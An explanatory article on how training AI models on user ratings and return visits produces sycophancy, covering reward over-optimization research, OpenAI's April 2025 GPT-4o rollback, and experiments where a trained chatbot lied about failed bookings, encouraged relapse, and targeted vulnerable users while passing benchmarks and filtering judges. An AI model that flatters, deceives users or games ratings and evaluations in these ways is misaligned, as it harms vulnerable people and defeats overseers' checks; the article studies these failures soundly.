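Suppose 10,000 users receive a candid review of their plans and 60% of them like it. Most of those who like it go on to fix their plans without rating the review, and only 2% press thumbs up, while 4% of those who dislike it press thumbs down. That makes 120 thumbs up and 160 thumbs down, or 43% approval. Another 10,000 users receive a flattering review and only 50% like it, but 5% of those who like it press thumbs up and 2% of those who dislike it press thumbs down. That makes 250 thumbs up and 100 thumbs down, or 71% approval. A reward model trained on these ratings would favor flattery, even though more users liked the candid review.

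Early ratings can also reverse the order of two answers. For example, the candid review might be worth 0.2 to the founder today and another 0.6 over the next year, while the flattering one is worth 0.5 today but does 0.4 of harm later. The candid review is worth more in total, 0.8 to 0.1, but if she rates them on what she has experienced so far, she will rate the flattering one higher, 0.5 to 0.2.

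In ordinary use, the person who rates an answer is usually the person who asked the question. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) that models trained on these ratings become more sycophantic than models trained on ratings from independent people. A user with a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that agrees with it, whereas an independent rater may not share the belief.

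Users can rate only the answers the assistant gives. A founder who presses thumbs up on a gentle review has not compared it with a blunt one. The problem is greater for assistants that offer help without being asked, since the alternative may have been to stay silent. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of such systems, that users' acceptance rate cannot by itself establish that the offers were valuable. That would require evidence about what would have happened without them.

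As a behavior becomes rarer, so do ratings of it. Suppose users rate one review in a thousand. If a model writes a million reviews and half are candid, the company will collect about 500 ratings of candid reviews. If only 1% are candid, it will collect about ten. The company then has very little new evidence that could show users would welcome more candor. Older evidence remains useful, though. Wolf and colleagues got better results by training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far than by using only the latest round.

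### Selection at release

How far release decisions alone can move a model depends partly on how many candidates there are. Suppose a company that never trains on user signals builds ten candidate models each month, runs an A/B test on all of them, and releases the one with the most return visits. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of ten will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Any trait that goes along with return visits will rise too:

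average shift in the trait = correlation with the metric × 1.54 standard deviations

If flattery correlates at 0.3 with return visits, the candidate with the most return visits will on average be 0.46 standard deviations more flattering than the typical candidate. The change from one release might be hard to notice. But if each winner is the starting point for the next month's candidates, and the spread and correlation stay the same, the increases add up to about 5.5 standard deviations over twelve releases. The candidates could differ in flattery for accidental reasons, such as the order of their training data.

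Shapira and colleagues prove a related result for individual answers. If a system writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, a behavior becomes more common when it is overrepresented near the top of the reward ranking. The larger N is, the more the very top of the ranking matters. The model's internal settings never change, so someone who looks for drift only in training would miss this shift.

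Testing more candidates makes the metric rise faster, which can look like better engineering. It also selects more strongly for everything correlated with the metric, and some of the winner's apparent lead is luck. OpenAI had positive A/B results when it decided to launch its April 2025 update.

### Goodhart's law

A measure tends to become less reliable once people start aiming at it. This idea is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. In AI training, the measure is a proxy for the intended goal, and over-optimization means pushing the proxy up so far that the goal suffers.

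A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a proxy can look good beforehand and still fail. A model has three possible answers to a request. The reward is based 60% on true acceptability and 40% on an irrelevant score.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Irrelevant score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
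| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

In the model's ordinary output, reward and acceptability correlate at about 0.88, which most teams would be happy with. Suppose the system drafts several answers and sends the one with the highest reward. With four drafts, average acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.84, because good answers get higher rewards than mediocre ones. With 35 drafts it falls to 0.65, and with 100 to 0.47, because the bad answer is usually among the drafts and always has the highest reward. The correlation was accurate, but it described ordinary output, in which the bad answer hardly ever appears.

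Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which the researchers used to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimized against the proxies, both by reinforcement learning and by picking the best of n answers, and tracked how the gold score changed.

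The gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score continued to climb. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and *a* and *b* as constants that depend on the proxy, the curves were

best of n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak and reduced the later decline. Penalizing distance from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

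The researchers attribute the eventual fall mainly to the proxy's failure on unfamiliar answers. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimization will then produce answers far longer than any in that data. Their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they caution that the curves might not hold for models that could.

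*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences directly, with no separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem. The true reward does not always improve at first. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), an experiment with legal reasoning models, it stayed near zero while the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 as the model acquired the surface features that the proxy rewarded.

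Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of feedback can support. In their theory, the attainable improvement grows roughly as

√(the smaller of K and log M)

where K is the permitted KL divergence from the reference and M is the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the ceiling by only about 41%. Letting the model move further than log M supports adds no real improvement and risks over-optimization. The predicted dependence on M closely fitted their experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They liken the whole process to picking a winner from random candidates using noisy comparisons, which is also a fair description of choosing a release by A/B test.

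Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback between rounds helps. Gao and colleagues predicted that the gains would grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds. When Wolf and colleagues tried it, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed, but improvements diminished after three rounds and some over-optimization remained after four.

Gao, Wolf, Aouad and their colleagues all treated a larger reward model as the truth, so in their experiments the rater is right by definition. Fresh labels can correct a proxy that predicts raters' preferences badly, but not a preference for flattery among the raters themselves. Gao and colleagues list the mismatch between labels and real human intent as a source of over-optimization that their experiments leave out. The simulations therefore probably understate the problem for products that learn from users.

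### When feedback improves the system

None of this means that learning from users usually makes a system worse. Suppose the proxy equals the true value plus independent random error, and both follow bell curves. Gao and colleagues show that the share of any gain in the proxy that is real is then

variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error)

If the variance of the true values is four times that of the errors, 80% of the gain in the proxy is real. The true result is lower than the proxy, but more optimization still improves it. Aouad and colleagues also tested noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, and improvement followed nearly the same curve.

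Errors do harm when they favor something that the model can learn to produce more often. Users who rate everything more harshly on Monday mornings add error to the data, but no style of answer can exploit it. Users who rate warm answers too generously create an error that the model can exploit in every conversation. For light optimization, Shapira and colleagues make this precise:

change in how often a behavior occurs ≈ covariance of the behavior with reward / β

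In the earlier example of flattery at 10%, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. Dividing by 0.5 gives a rise of 1.8 percentage points, close to the exact answer. The factor 0.1 × 0.9 would be smaller if flattery were rarer, so training adds little flattery to a model that almost never flatters.

The covariance can be negative, in which case the same training makes a model more candid. Shapira and colleagues collected questions in which the user expresses a mistaken belief, and for each one generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. When they scored the answers with publicly available reward models, the agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When they picked the highest-scoring of N answers, sycophancy increased with N on those questions and decreased on the others. A team that looked only at the overall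 average could therefore miss a substantial group of users for whom the assistant was getting worse. The reward models were not those of any deployed assistant, so the percentages may be different in real products.

Heavy optimization is much safer when the reward is close to the goal. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to operate everyday applications. They considered partial credit an imperfect proxy, so they rewarded the agent only when it passed every automatic test of the finished task. They also kept the base model as the fixed reference. The agent's score rose by more than 50 percentage points. Few user signals are this close to what developers want, although a report that a program crashed comes closer than a thumbs up for a business plan.

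Whether an error is small enough to ignore depends on how many other errors favor the same behavior and how often training repeats it. If each of the three new signals in the dilution example had favored flattery by 0.05 instead of 0.12, the candid review would still have led by 0.15 after all three were added. With a moving reference, even a reward advantage of 0.01 would raise flattery's share of reviews from 10% to 45% in 100 rounds, or just under two years of weekly updates.

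## What happened when ChatGPT was trained on its users' preferences?

In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, three days after finishing its release. The company published two explanations within a week. Later that year, reporters at the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal described the decisions behind the update, relying partly on employees who spoke anonymously. The company and the employees largely agree on the order of events but differ on how clear a warning OpenAI had.

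### Return visits and head-to-head choices

For years, OpenAI cared mainly about whether its researchers' demonstrations impressed people. In early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the product each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. Their Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that by April 2025, the rate at which users came back each day or week had become an important measure.

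OpenAI chose this measure deliberately, but a count of return visits can't distinguish users who were helped from users who were flattered.

OpenAI also used users' choices in training. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Journal report, describes an internal shift toward feedback from users rather than professional evaluations of ChatGPT's answers. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT was showing users a pair of answers and asking which they preferred. People involved in training told the Journal that GPT-4o learned from a distillation of these choices, a method known inside the company as LUPO, for "local user preference optimization."

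According to the Journal, prerelease versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals improved little on internal tests of subjects such as science and reasoning, but daily use rose sharply. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump. Science tests don't reward readable prose or flattery, so either could explain this pattern. The Journal reported that engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

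In its explanations of the April update, OpenAI mentions side-by-side comparisons only as a way to test models, so the evidence for LUPO comes from the Journal's sources. If they are right, the company decided to train on what users chose. They describe no decision to make the model agree with people more, so that change would have been drift that began before April 2025.

### The April 2025 update

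To prepare the update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different recipe. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried these on some of ChatGPT's users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. HH was therefore released partly because it was popular with users, whatever its training had rewarded.

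OpenAI says the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, fresher data, and improvements to memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. One of the changes was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company considered this signal useful because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong.

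The new version generally did well on fixed sets of test requests, including the tests of behavior, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release checked mainly for direct harm by malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a model that agreed too readily with well-meaning ones. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the assistant, but none of the company's release tests measured sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

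The doubts came from people who had tested the model by talking to it, which OpenAI's staff call a "vibe check." According to OpenAI, some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had said HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss HH's sycophancy.

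Both versions could be accurate if the Slack discussion never reached the formal test results. But OpenAI's version implies that the company launched despite a vague unease, while the employees' version implies that it launched even though testers had already correctly diagnosed the problem.

OpenAI knew that its testers' judgment conflicted with its measurements. It sided with the measurements because the users who tried the model had responded well, and it later called this the wrong decision. The model's increased sycophancy was drift, since the company's own specification discouraged sycophancy and nobody set out to increase it. The release is harder to classify because people with the authority to stop HH heard an objection and overruled it, but they were choosing a popular model and did not see themselves as adopting a new goal.

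### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that the update had improved ChatGPT's intelligence and personality. Users began complaining almost immediately. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe," ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The programmer Simon Willison described on his blog a case in which ChatGPT advised a user to invest $30,000 in a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick. More seriously, OpenAI reported that the model had also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

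By Sunday, the company could see that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. It began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o on Monday, April 28, and finished about 24 hours later. On Tuesday afternoon, Fortune reported, Altman announced that the update was gone for free users and should be gone for paying users later that day.

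The restored version was probably sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, released in late March, and count it among the sycophantic versions because Altman had publicly complained about "the last couple of" updates. They report that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding. According to the article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company instead returned to a version from November 2024, but OpenAI's own phrase, "the previous GPT-4o version," fits the March release better.

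Other evidence suggests that the trouble started before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. And months after the rollback, GPT-4o still gave sycophantic replies to 14.5% of prompts designed to elicit them, compared with less than 6% for GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025).

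The rollback undid only the changes made since the March version. If a company treats its last release as the baseline, it will keep any drift already in that release, much as officials who reset a weapon program's baseline can lose track of the original plan.

### What caused the flattery?

Outsiders first suspected the system prompt because they could read it. A user had extracted its text from before and after the Sunday change. The earlier prompt told the model to "try to match the user's vibe," and its replacement told it to be direct and avoid sycophantic flattery. Willison at first thought the earlier line was the cause, but later added that OpenAI had ruled it out and that other observers had seen it in the prompt for much longer. A long-standing instruction could have contributed to the flattery, but it does not explain a sudden increase. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI training,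 pointed out that OpenAI had also changed the model itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical report on the later model, describes system prompts as easy to modify but less influential than post-training.

The evidence that memory contributed is somewhat stronger. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Some effect is plausible because an assistant that remembers a user's opinions has more to agree with.

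The leading suspected cause is the weight that training gave to users' approval. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams investigating HH reached much the same conclusion, that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Interconnects, and later Shapira and colleagues, also suspected the practice of having users rate answers to their own requests.

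In a longer account published on May 2, OpenAI gave an "early assessment" that several changes had combined to weaken the primary reward signal, the dilution described earlier. This does not really conflict with the simpler explanation, because giving more weight to approval in a weighted sum means giving relatively less to everything else.

Neither explanation covers the March version. If OpenAI added the thumbs to the reward only in April, the thumbs can't have made an earlier release sycophantic. Willison was surprised that the company seemed to be using them for the first time, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. OpenAI's first post had described training on thumbs as though it were an established practice. LUPO could explain the March version, since users' choices between answers would already have pushed GPT-4o toward agreement before the thumbs pushed it further.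 This seems the most likely history, though it depends on the Journal's sources and on the Times's judgment that GG was sycophantic too.

OpenAI could test these explanations by retraining the April model several times, leaving out one change each time, and measuring how sycophantic each version is. It reports no such experiment in its two accounts. It is reasonable to believe that user approval was an important cause, but without that experiment nobody outside the company can say how much of the increase in sycophancy it explains.

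### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

In its two explanations, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy to its release tests and to treat behavior problems, including problems with personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests, check more thoroughly whether models followed its specification, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model before release. It would also revise how it used feedback, offer a choice of personalities, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

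| Promise | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | OpenAI published sycophancy scores for GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| Block launches over behavior, even if A/B results look good | OpenAI reported that GPT-5's optional personalities met its internal bar for sycophancy, which implies that it had set one |
| Give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction | OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it had changed how it used feedback, but gave no details |
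| Offer a choice of personalities | ChatGPT gained four in August 2025 and more later |

The first promise has the best evidence behind it. OpenAI scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use, then used the score as a reward signal in training. Training thus directly penalized a behavior that no release test had tracked in April. On a fixed set of test messages, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model and 0.040 for its slower reasoning model. In early A/B tests, the share of sycophantic answers in real conversations was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users.

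The results from real conversations are more convincing because they cover requests that nobody chose in advance. But the system card does not explain whether the same method scored answers in both training and testing. If so, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid the kinds of flattery that this method detects, and a review that sounds candid but leaves out the founder's $2 loss might still pass.

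OpenAI also extended its testing to cover how its models respond to people in distress. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* describes an update of October 3, 2025, for which the company consulted more than 170 mental health experts. The update reduced responses that fell short of the desired behavior by 65% to 80%. The addendum also published baseline tests for judging later models.

OpenAI's promise to block launches is the hardest to check from outside, because companies seldom announce the versions they decide not to release. Another candidate that users love and expert testers distrust would test it, but the public would probably learn of that candidate only if OpenAI again made the wrong choice and released it.

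### GPT-5 and the users who missed GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it made the new model the default and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that reducing sycophancy can reduce user satisfaction. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder, and a few felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

The company had strong reasons not to return to the old behavior. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis that would not otherwise have happened, but they suggest that excessive agreement can harm people. In October, the nonprofit Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists found that GPT-5 was better than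 GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but still missed harmful patterns that emerged over a long conversation.

Whether GPT-4o's return was a correction or a retreat depends on what its users missed. According to OpenAI (2026), some subscribers wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and some preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. A warm assistant can still tell the founder that she loses $2 on every box. But usage data doesn't distinguish people who return to GPT-4o because it is kind from those who return because it praises everything.

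Letting users choose a personality is a sensible response to this problem. GPT-5's first four options were Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, and OpenAI required all of them to pass its sycophancy tests. By late November, users could also choose styles such as "candid" or "friendly," and ChatGPT later had separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI says it changed the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in direct response to feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o. It made this change deliberately and announced it openly. The change leaves the intended goal intact as long as a warmer style doesn't also make the assistant more agreeable about facts and plans. A developer can check this only by testing each style for sycophancy.

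With GPT-5, OpenAI also began using user signals to train a router, the component of ChatGPT that decides whether the fast model or the reasoning model should answer a request. The router was trained continuously on when users switched models, how often they preferred particular responses, and whether answers were correct. A router that learned too much from approval could send people to the wrong model, but it would not change how either model writes. OpenAI therefore kept learning from its users after April, though it had added a penalty for one known side effect of doing so.

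### New usage targets

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four of them told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he wrote that the company was facing its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. One goal in an attached memo was to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Earlier that month, Altman had posted that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT more personable again.

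The target is consistent with what OpenAI had told the public in August, when it rejected time spent as a measure of success but accepted return visits, but it changes the pressure on employees. When they track return visits to learn whether a product is useful, they can accept a month in which visits fall. With ten weeks to raise visits by 5%, they have a reason to favor whichever candidate brings people back. OpenAI had chosen HH that way, though by the time it set this target it also had tests for sycophancy.

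In a December memo, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. He told employees to pause side projects, such as the Sora video generator, for eight weeks and to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals." Schechner and colleagues took this as a call to rely more on data such as one-click feedback. They report that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of the approach and could now benefit from the engagement it produced.

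"Better use" could also mean filtering the signals more carefully or giving more weight to the informative ones, but another line in the memo supports the Journal's reading. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* that Altman wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena, a site that shows people two models' answers to the same prompt and ranks the models by which answers people prefer. To rank first there, a model has to give the answers people pick, which is what LUPO is said to have trained GPT-4o to do.

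If OpenAI did give user signals more weight after this memo, it did so deliberately, because the chief executive had asked for it in writing. The model's behavior could still drift toward whatever those signals reward. OpenAI was better prepared for such drift than it had been in April, but only for the side effects it had learned to measure.

By February 2026, ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to an internal message from Altman described in Reuters' *ChatGPT Growing Faster Than 10% Per Month* (2026). That figure can't show whether user signals caused the growth, because OpenAI had meanwhile moved most of its users to a new model, GPT-5.2, and a product can grow for many reasons unrelated to training.

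### GPT-4o's retirement and what OpenAI has said since

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI gave two weeks' notice that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It argued that newer models offered the warmth and creative help that people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI removed the model from ordinary ChatGPT accounts on February 13. According to an OpenAI help page, business and education customers could use it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3.

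The 0.1% figure is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks. OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). If the percentage covers all users, most of them could not have chosen the model however much they liked it. ChatGPT also had more than 800 million weekly users, so even a tiny share could mean several hundred thousand people a day. Still, OpenAI had deliberately decided that a small, devoted group should not determine which model it kept, and it announced its reasons, explaining this removal better than the abrupt one in August.

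OpenAI has since become more explicit about the difference between pleasing users and serving them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a new passage in which the company warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need its abilities. The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision.

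The passage describes the failure of April 2025 well. Under it, the assistant should tell the founder about her $2 loss even if she was hoping for praise. But the passage covers how the model should behave, and doesn't limit how much OpenAI trains on thumbs ratings, comparisons and return visits. In its 2026 retirement notice, the company described what it had learned from users, such as their wish for a warmer assistant, but didn't disclose how much weight their signals carried in training. If ChatGPT became more agreeable again, people outside the company would have to detect it from its answers, as they did in April 2025.

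## What do controlled experiments show about training on user ratings?

Researchers can isolate the effect of user ratings by training a model on them and comparing its behavior before and after. In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a chatbot on feedback from simulated users, and it learned to lie about bookings and encourage users with addictions to relapse. Later studies of ordinary preference training found much weaker effects, and in some cases the training made models less sycophantic.

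### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already gone through safety training, and repeated a four-step loop:

1. The current model talks with thousands of simulated users.
2. Another model, playing the user, rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers label the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs down.
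4. Training makes the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely, and the updated model begins the next round.

They trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad. This suits real feedback because a user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down has usually seen only one answer. They trained until the ratings stopped rising, then examined the highest-rated version, since a company would probably release that one.

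The conversations began from about 128,000 prompts, on 28 topics in four settings.

| Setting | Topics | Starting prompts | What earns a better rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 12 | 76,800 | Supporting a harmful desire, such as a return to gambling |
| Booking | 4 | 12,800 | Not admitting that the booking failed |
| Advice about a risk | 8 | 25,600 | The user takes the risk and enjoys it |
| Politics | 4 | 12,800 | Agreeing with the user's views |

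Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere, except in some of its advice about risks and its tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. When a restaurant's reservation system returned an error, the trained model told a couple it had booked their anniversary table. It also told a transplant patient that missing one dose of an anti-rejection drug probably wouldn't matter much.

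The researchers saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, with 27 billion parameters. Some of the behavior also spread to new situations. A model trained only on advice about risks consistently lied about bookings too.

### When 2% of users are vulnerable

Most people who ask for help with an addiction would not reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with a mix of users, as few as 2% of whom rewarded harmful encouragement. The model also saw notes about each user, like those an assistant with a memory feature might keep. The notes described these vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

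The trained model encouraged harmful behavior in the vulnerable users and gave the others appropriate advice. For example, it advised two versions of a chef who had shouted at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the model suggested looking for the causes of his anger, but when they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

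A simple calculation shows why training would favor this. Suppose harmful encouragement raises a vulnerable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 3. With 2% of users vulnerable, the average rating changes by

encourage everyone: 3 × 0.02 − 3 × 0.98 = −2.88

encourage only the vulnerable: 3 × 0.02 = +0.06

A model gets the best ratings by behaving well with all users, unless it can tell which few will rate harmful behavior highly. It then gets slightly higher ratings by harming those users. Paid raters offer less opportunity for this because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

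The harm done to vulnerable users hardly depended on how rare they were. In a post about their work, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of examples probably matters more than their share of the training data. They compare this to a language model, which can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5% of its training text. If 2% of a product's 10 million users are vulnerable, that is 200,000 people.

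In the more cautious conference version of the paper, Williams and colleagues note that targeting depends partly on how easily a model can identify vulnerable users. They tested this with populations in which half the users were vulnerable. When the notes on the two groups differed only in whether users liked red or blue, the model learned to target the users who liked red. When both groups began with identical messages and no distinguishing notes, the model had to work out who was vulnerable from a second exchange. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others. When the only clues were subtle differences in a single message, the model struggled to tell the groups apart.

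*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes how a small group of ordinary users can make a model give other people false information by submitting a small amount of malicious feedback.

### Why standard tests missed the change

If a model harms every vulnerable user and nobody else, 2% of its therapy conversations are harmful. If those conversations make up 1% of a general assistant's use, one in 5,000 of all its conversations is harmful. Average ratings would have risen slightly, so an A/B test comparing them would favor the harmful version.

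Williams and colleagues also ran three public benchmarks. Two came from Sharma and colleagues, who had found sycophancy in five AI assistants in 2023. One measures how much a user's hint about the answer to a quiz question changes the model's accuracy. The other measures how much the model's feedback on a piece of work changes when the user claims to like it or to have written it. The third benchmark measures how often the model completes sentences in a toxic way. Higher scores are worse on all three.

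| Model | Answers | Feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users vulnerable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% vulnerable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice about a risk | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

On the benchmark questions, the model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original, and the one that lied about bookings scored the same. The questions contain no notes about a gullible user, so nothing in them prompts the harmful behavior. When a reader suggested adding such notes, Williams expected the scores to look much worse. He thought a company could afford to test periodically with each user's stored memory, but that the tests would probably still miss some of the harm.

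### Safety data and a filtering judge

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing examples from two public safety datasets into each round of training. This made little difference, even when those examples were 75% of the data. Yet the model's benchmark scores in the therapy setting improved to 0.06, 0.24 and 0.04, so a company relying on those benchmarks would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

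The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tested versions that gave it a general instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and also tried training on the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was clearly the best, and the benefits did not reliably add up when versions were combined.

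In the therapy and politics settings, the judge identified most of the harmful conversations, and by the end it was rejecting almost every therapy conversation, but the model still became harmful. Among the borderline conversations that passed, the more indulgent replies tended to get higher ratings, and training apparently made the model much more indulgent than any example it was trained on. If so, removing the worst examples isn't enough, because the remaining data can still favor slightly worse replies over slightly better ones, which is much harder to check for.

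In the booking setting, the model stopped lying and began to discourage people from booking. It warned a user who wanted a film festival pass that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring, and suggested trying a shorter film first. The judge was shown that the booking tool had failed, and its instructions listed hiding such errors as an example of deception, but it often let these replies through.

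Reading the model's reasoning did not solve the problem either. When the researchers asked a trained model to think privately before it replied, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Training had never scored this reasoning. However, the researchers' instructions were written to press the model hard to explain its motives, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer.

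### How much can simulated users prove?

Williams and colleagues designed the settings so that harmful replies earned better ratings. The booking tool always failed, and users who took a risk always had a good time. The experiments therefore show what training on such ratings can do, but not how often real people give them. The researchers accept this limit. They set out to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible conditions, and argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real users would reward manipulation.

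That defense is reasonable, but it requires more than the existence of such a minority. Every conversation in the simulation received a score, whereas real users seldom rate anything. If one conversation in a thousand is rated, 200,000 vulnerable users with one relevant conversation each would supply only 200 ratings. Those ratings would also have to be consistent enough for training to find the pattern. In three of the four settings, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was both the model being trained and the model simulating the users, so some of what it learned may reflect its own predictions of how people rate.

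The model is also far weaker than current assistants. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective, which is plausible because a stronger model can identify and persuade users more easily. They tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, but the training was too unstable to test their prediction and did not produce significantly more harm.

The researchers did not run the experiment on real people because it would have been expensive and possibly unethical. For evidence from humans, they cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), in which people had a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After training on human feedback, the model was better at convincing them it was right, but no better at the reading and programming tasks.

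This support has since weakened. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (who also led the 2024 study with Williams) found major bugs in Wen and colleagues' experiments that made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. When they corrected the problems and reran just one of the settings, they found no evidence for the original claim. The effect could still exist in other settings, but Wen and colleagues' results are no longer good evidence for it.

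### Does ordinary preference training increase sycophancy?

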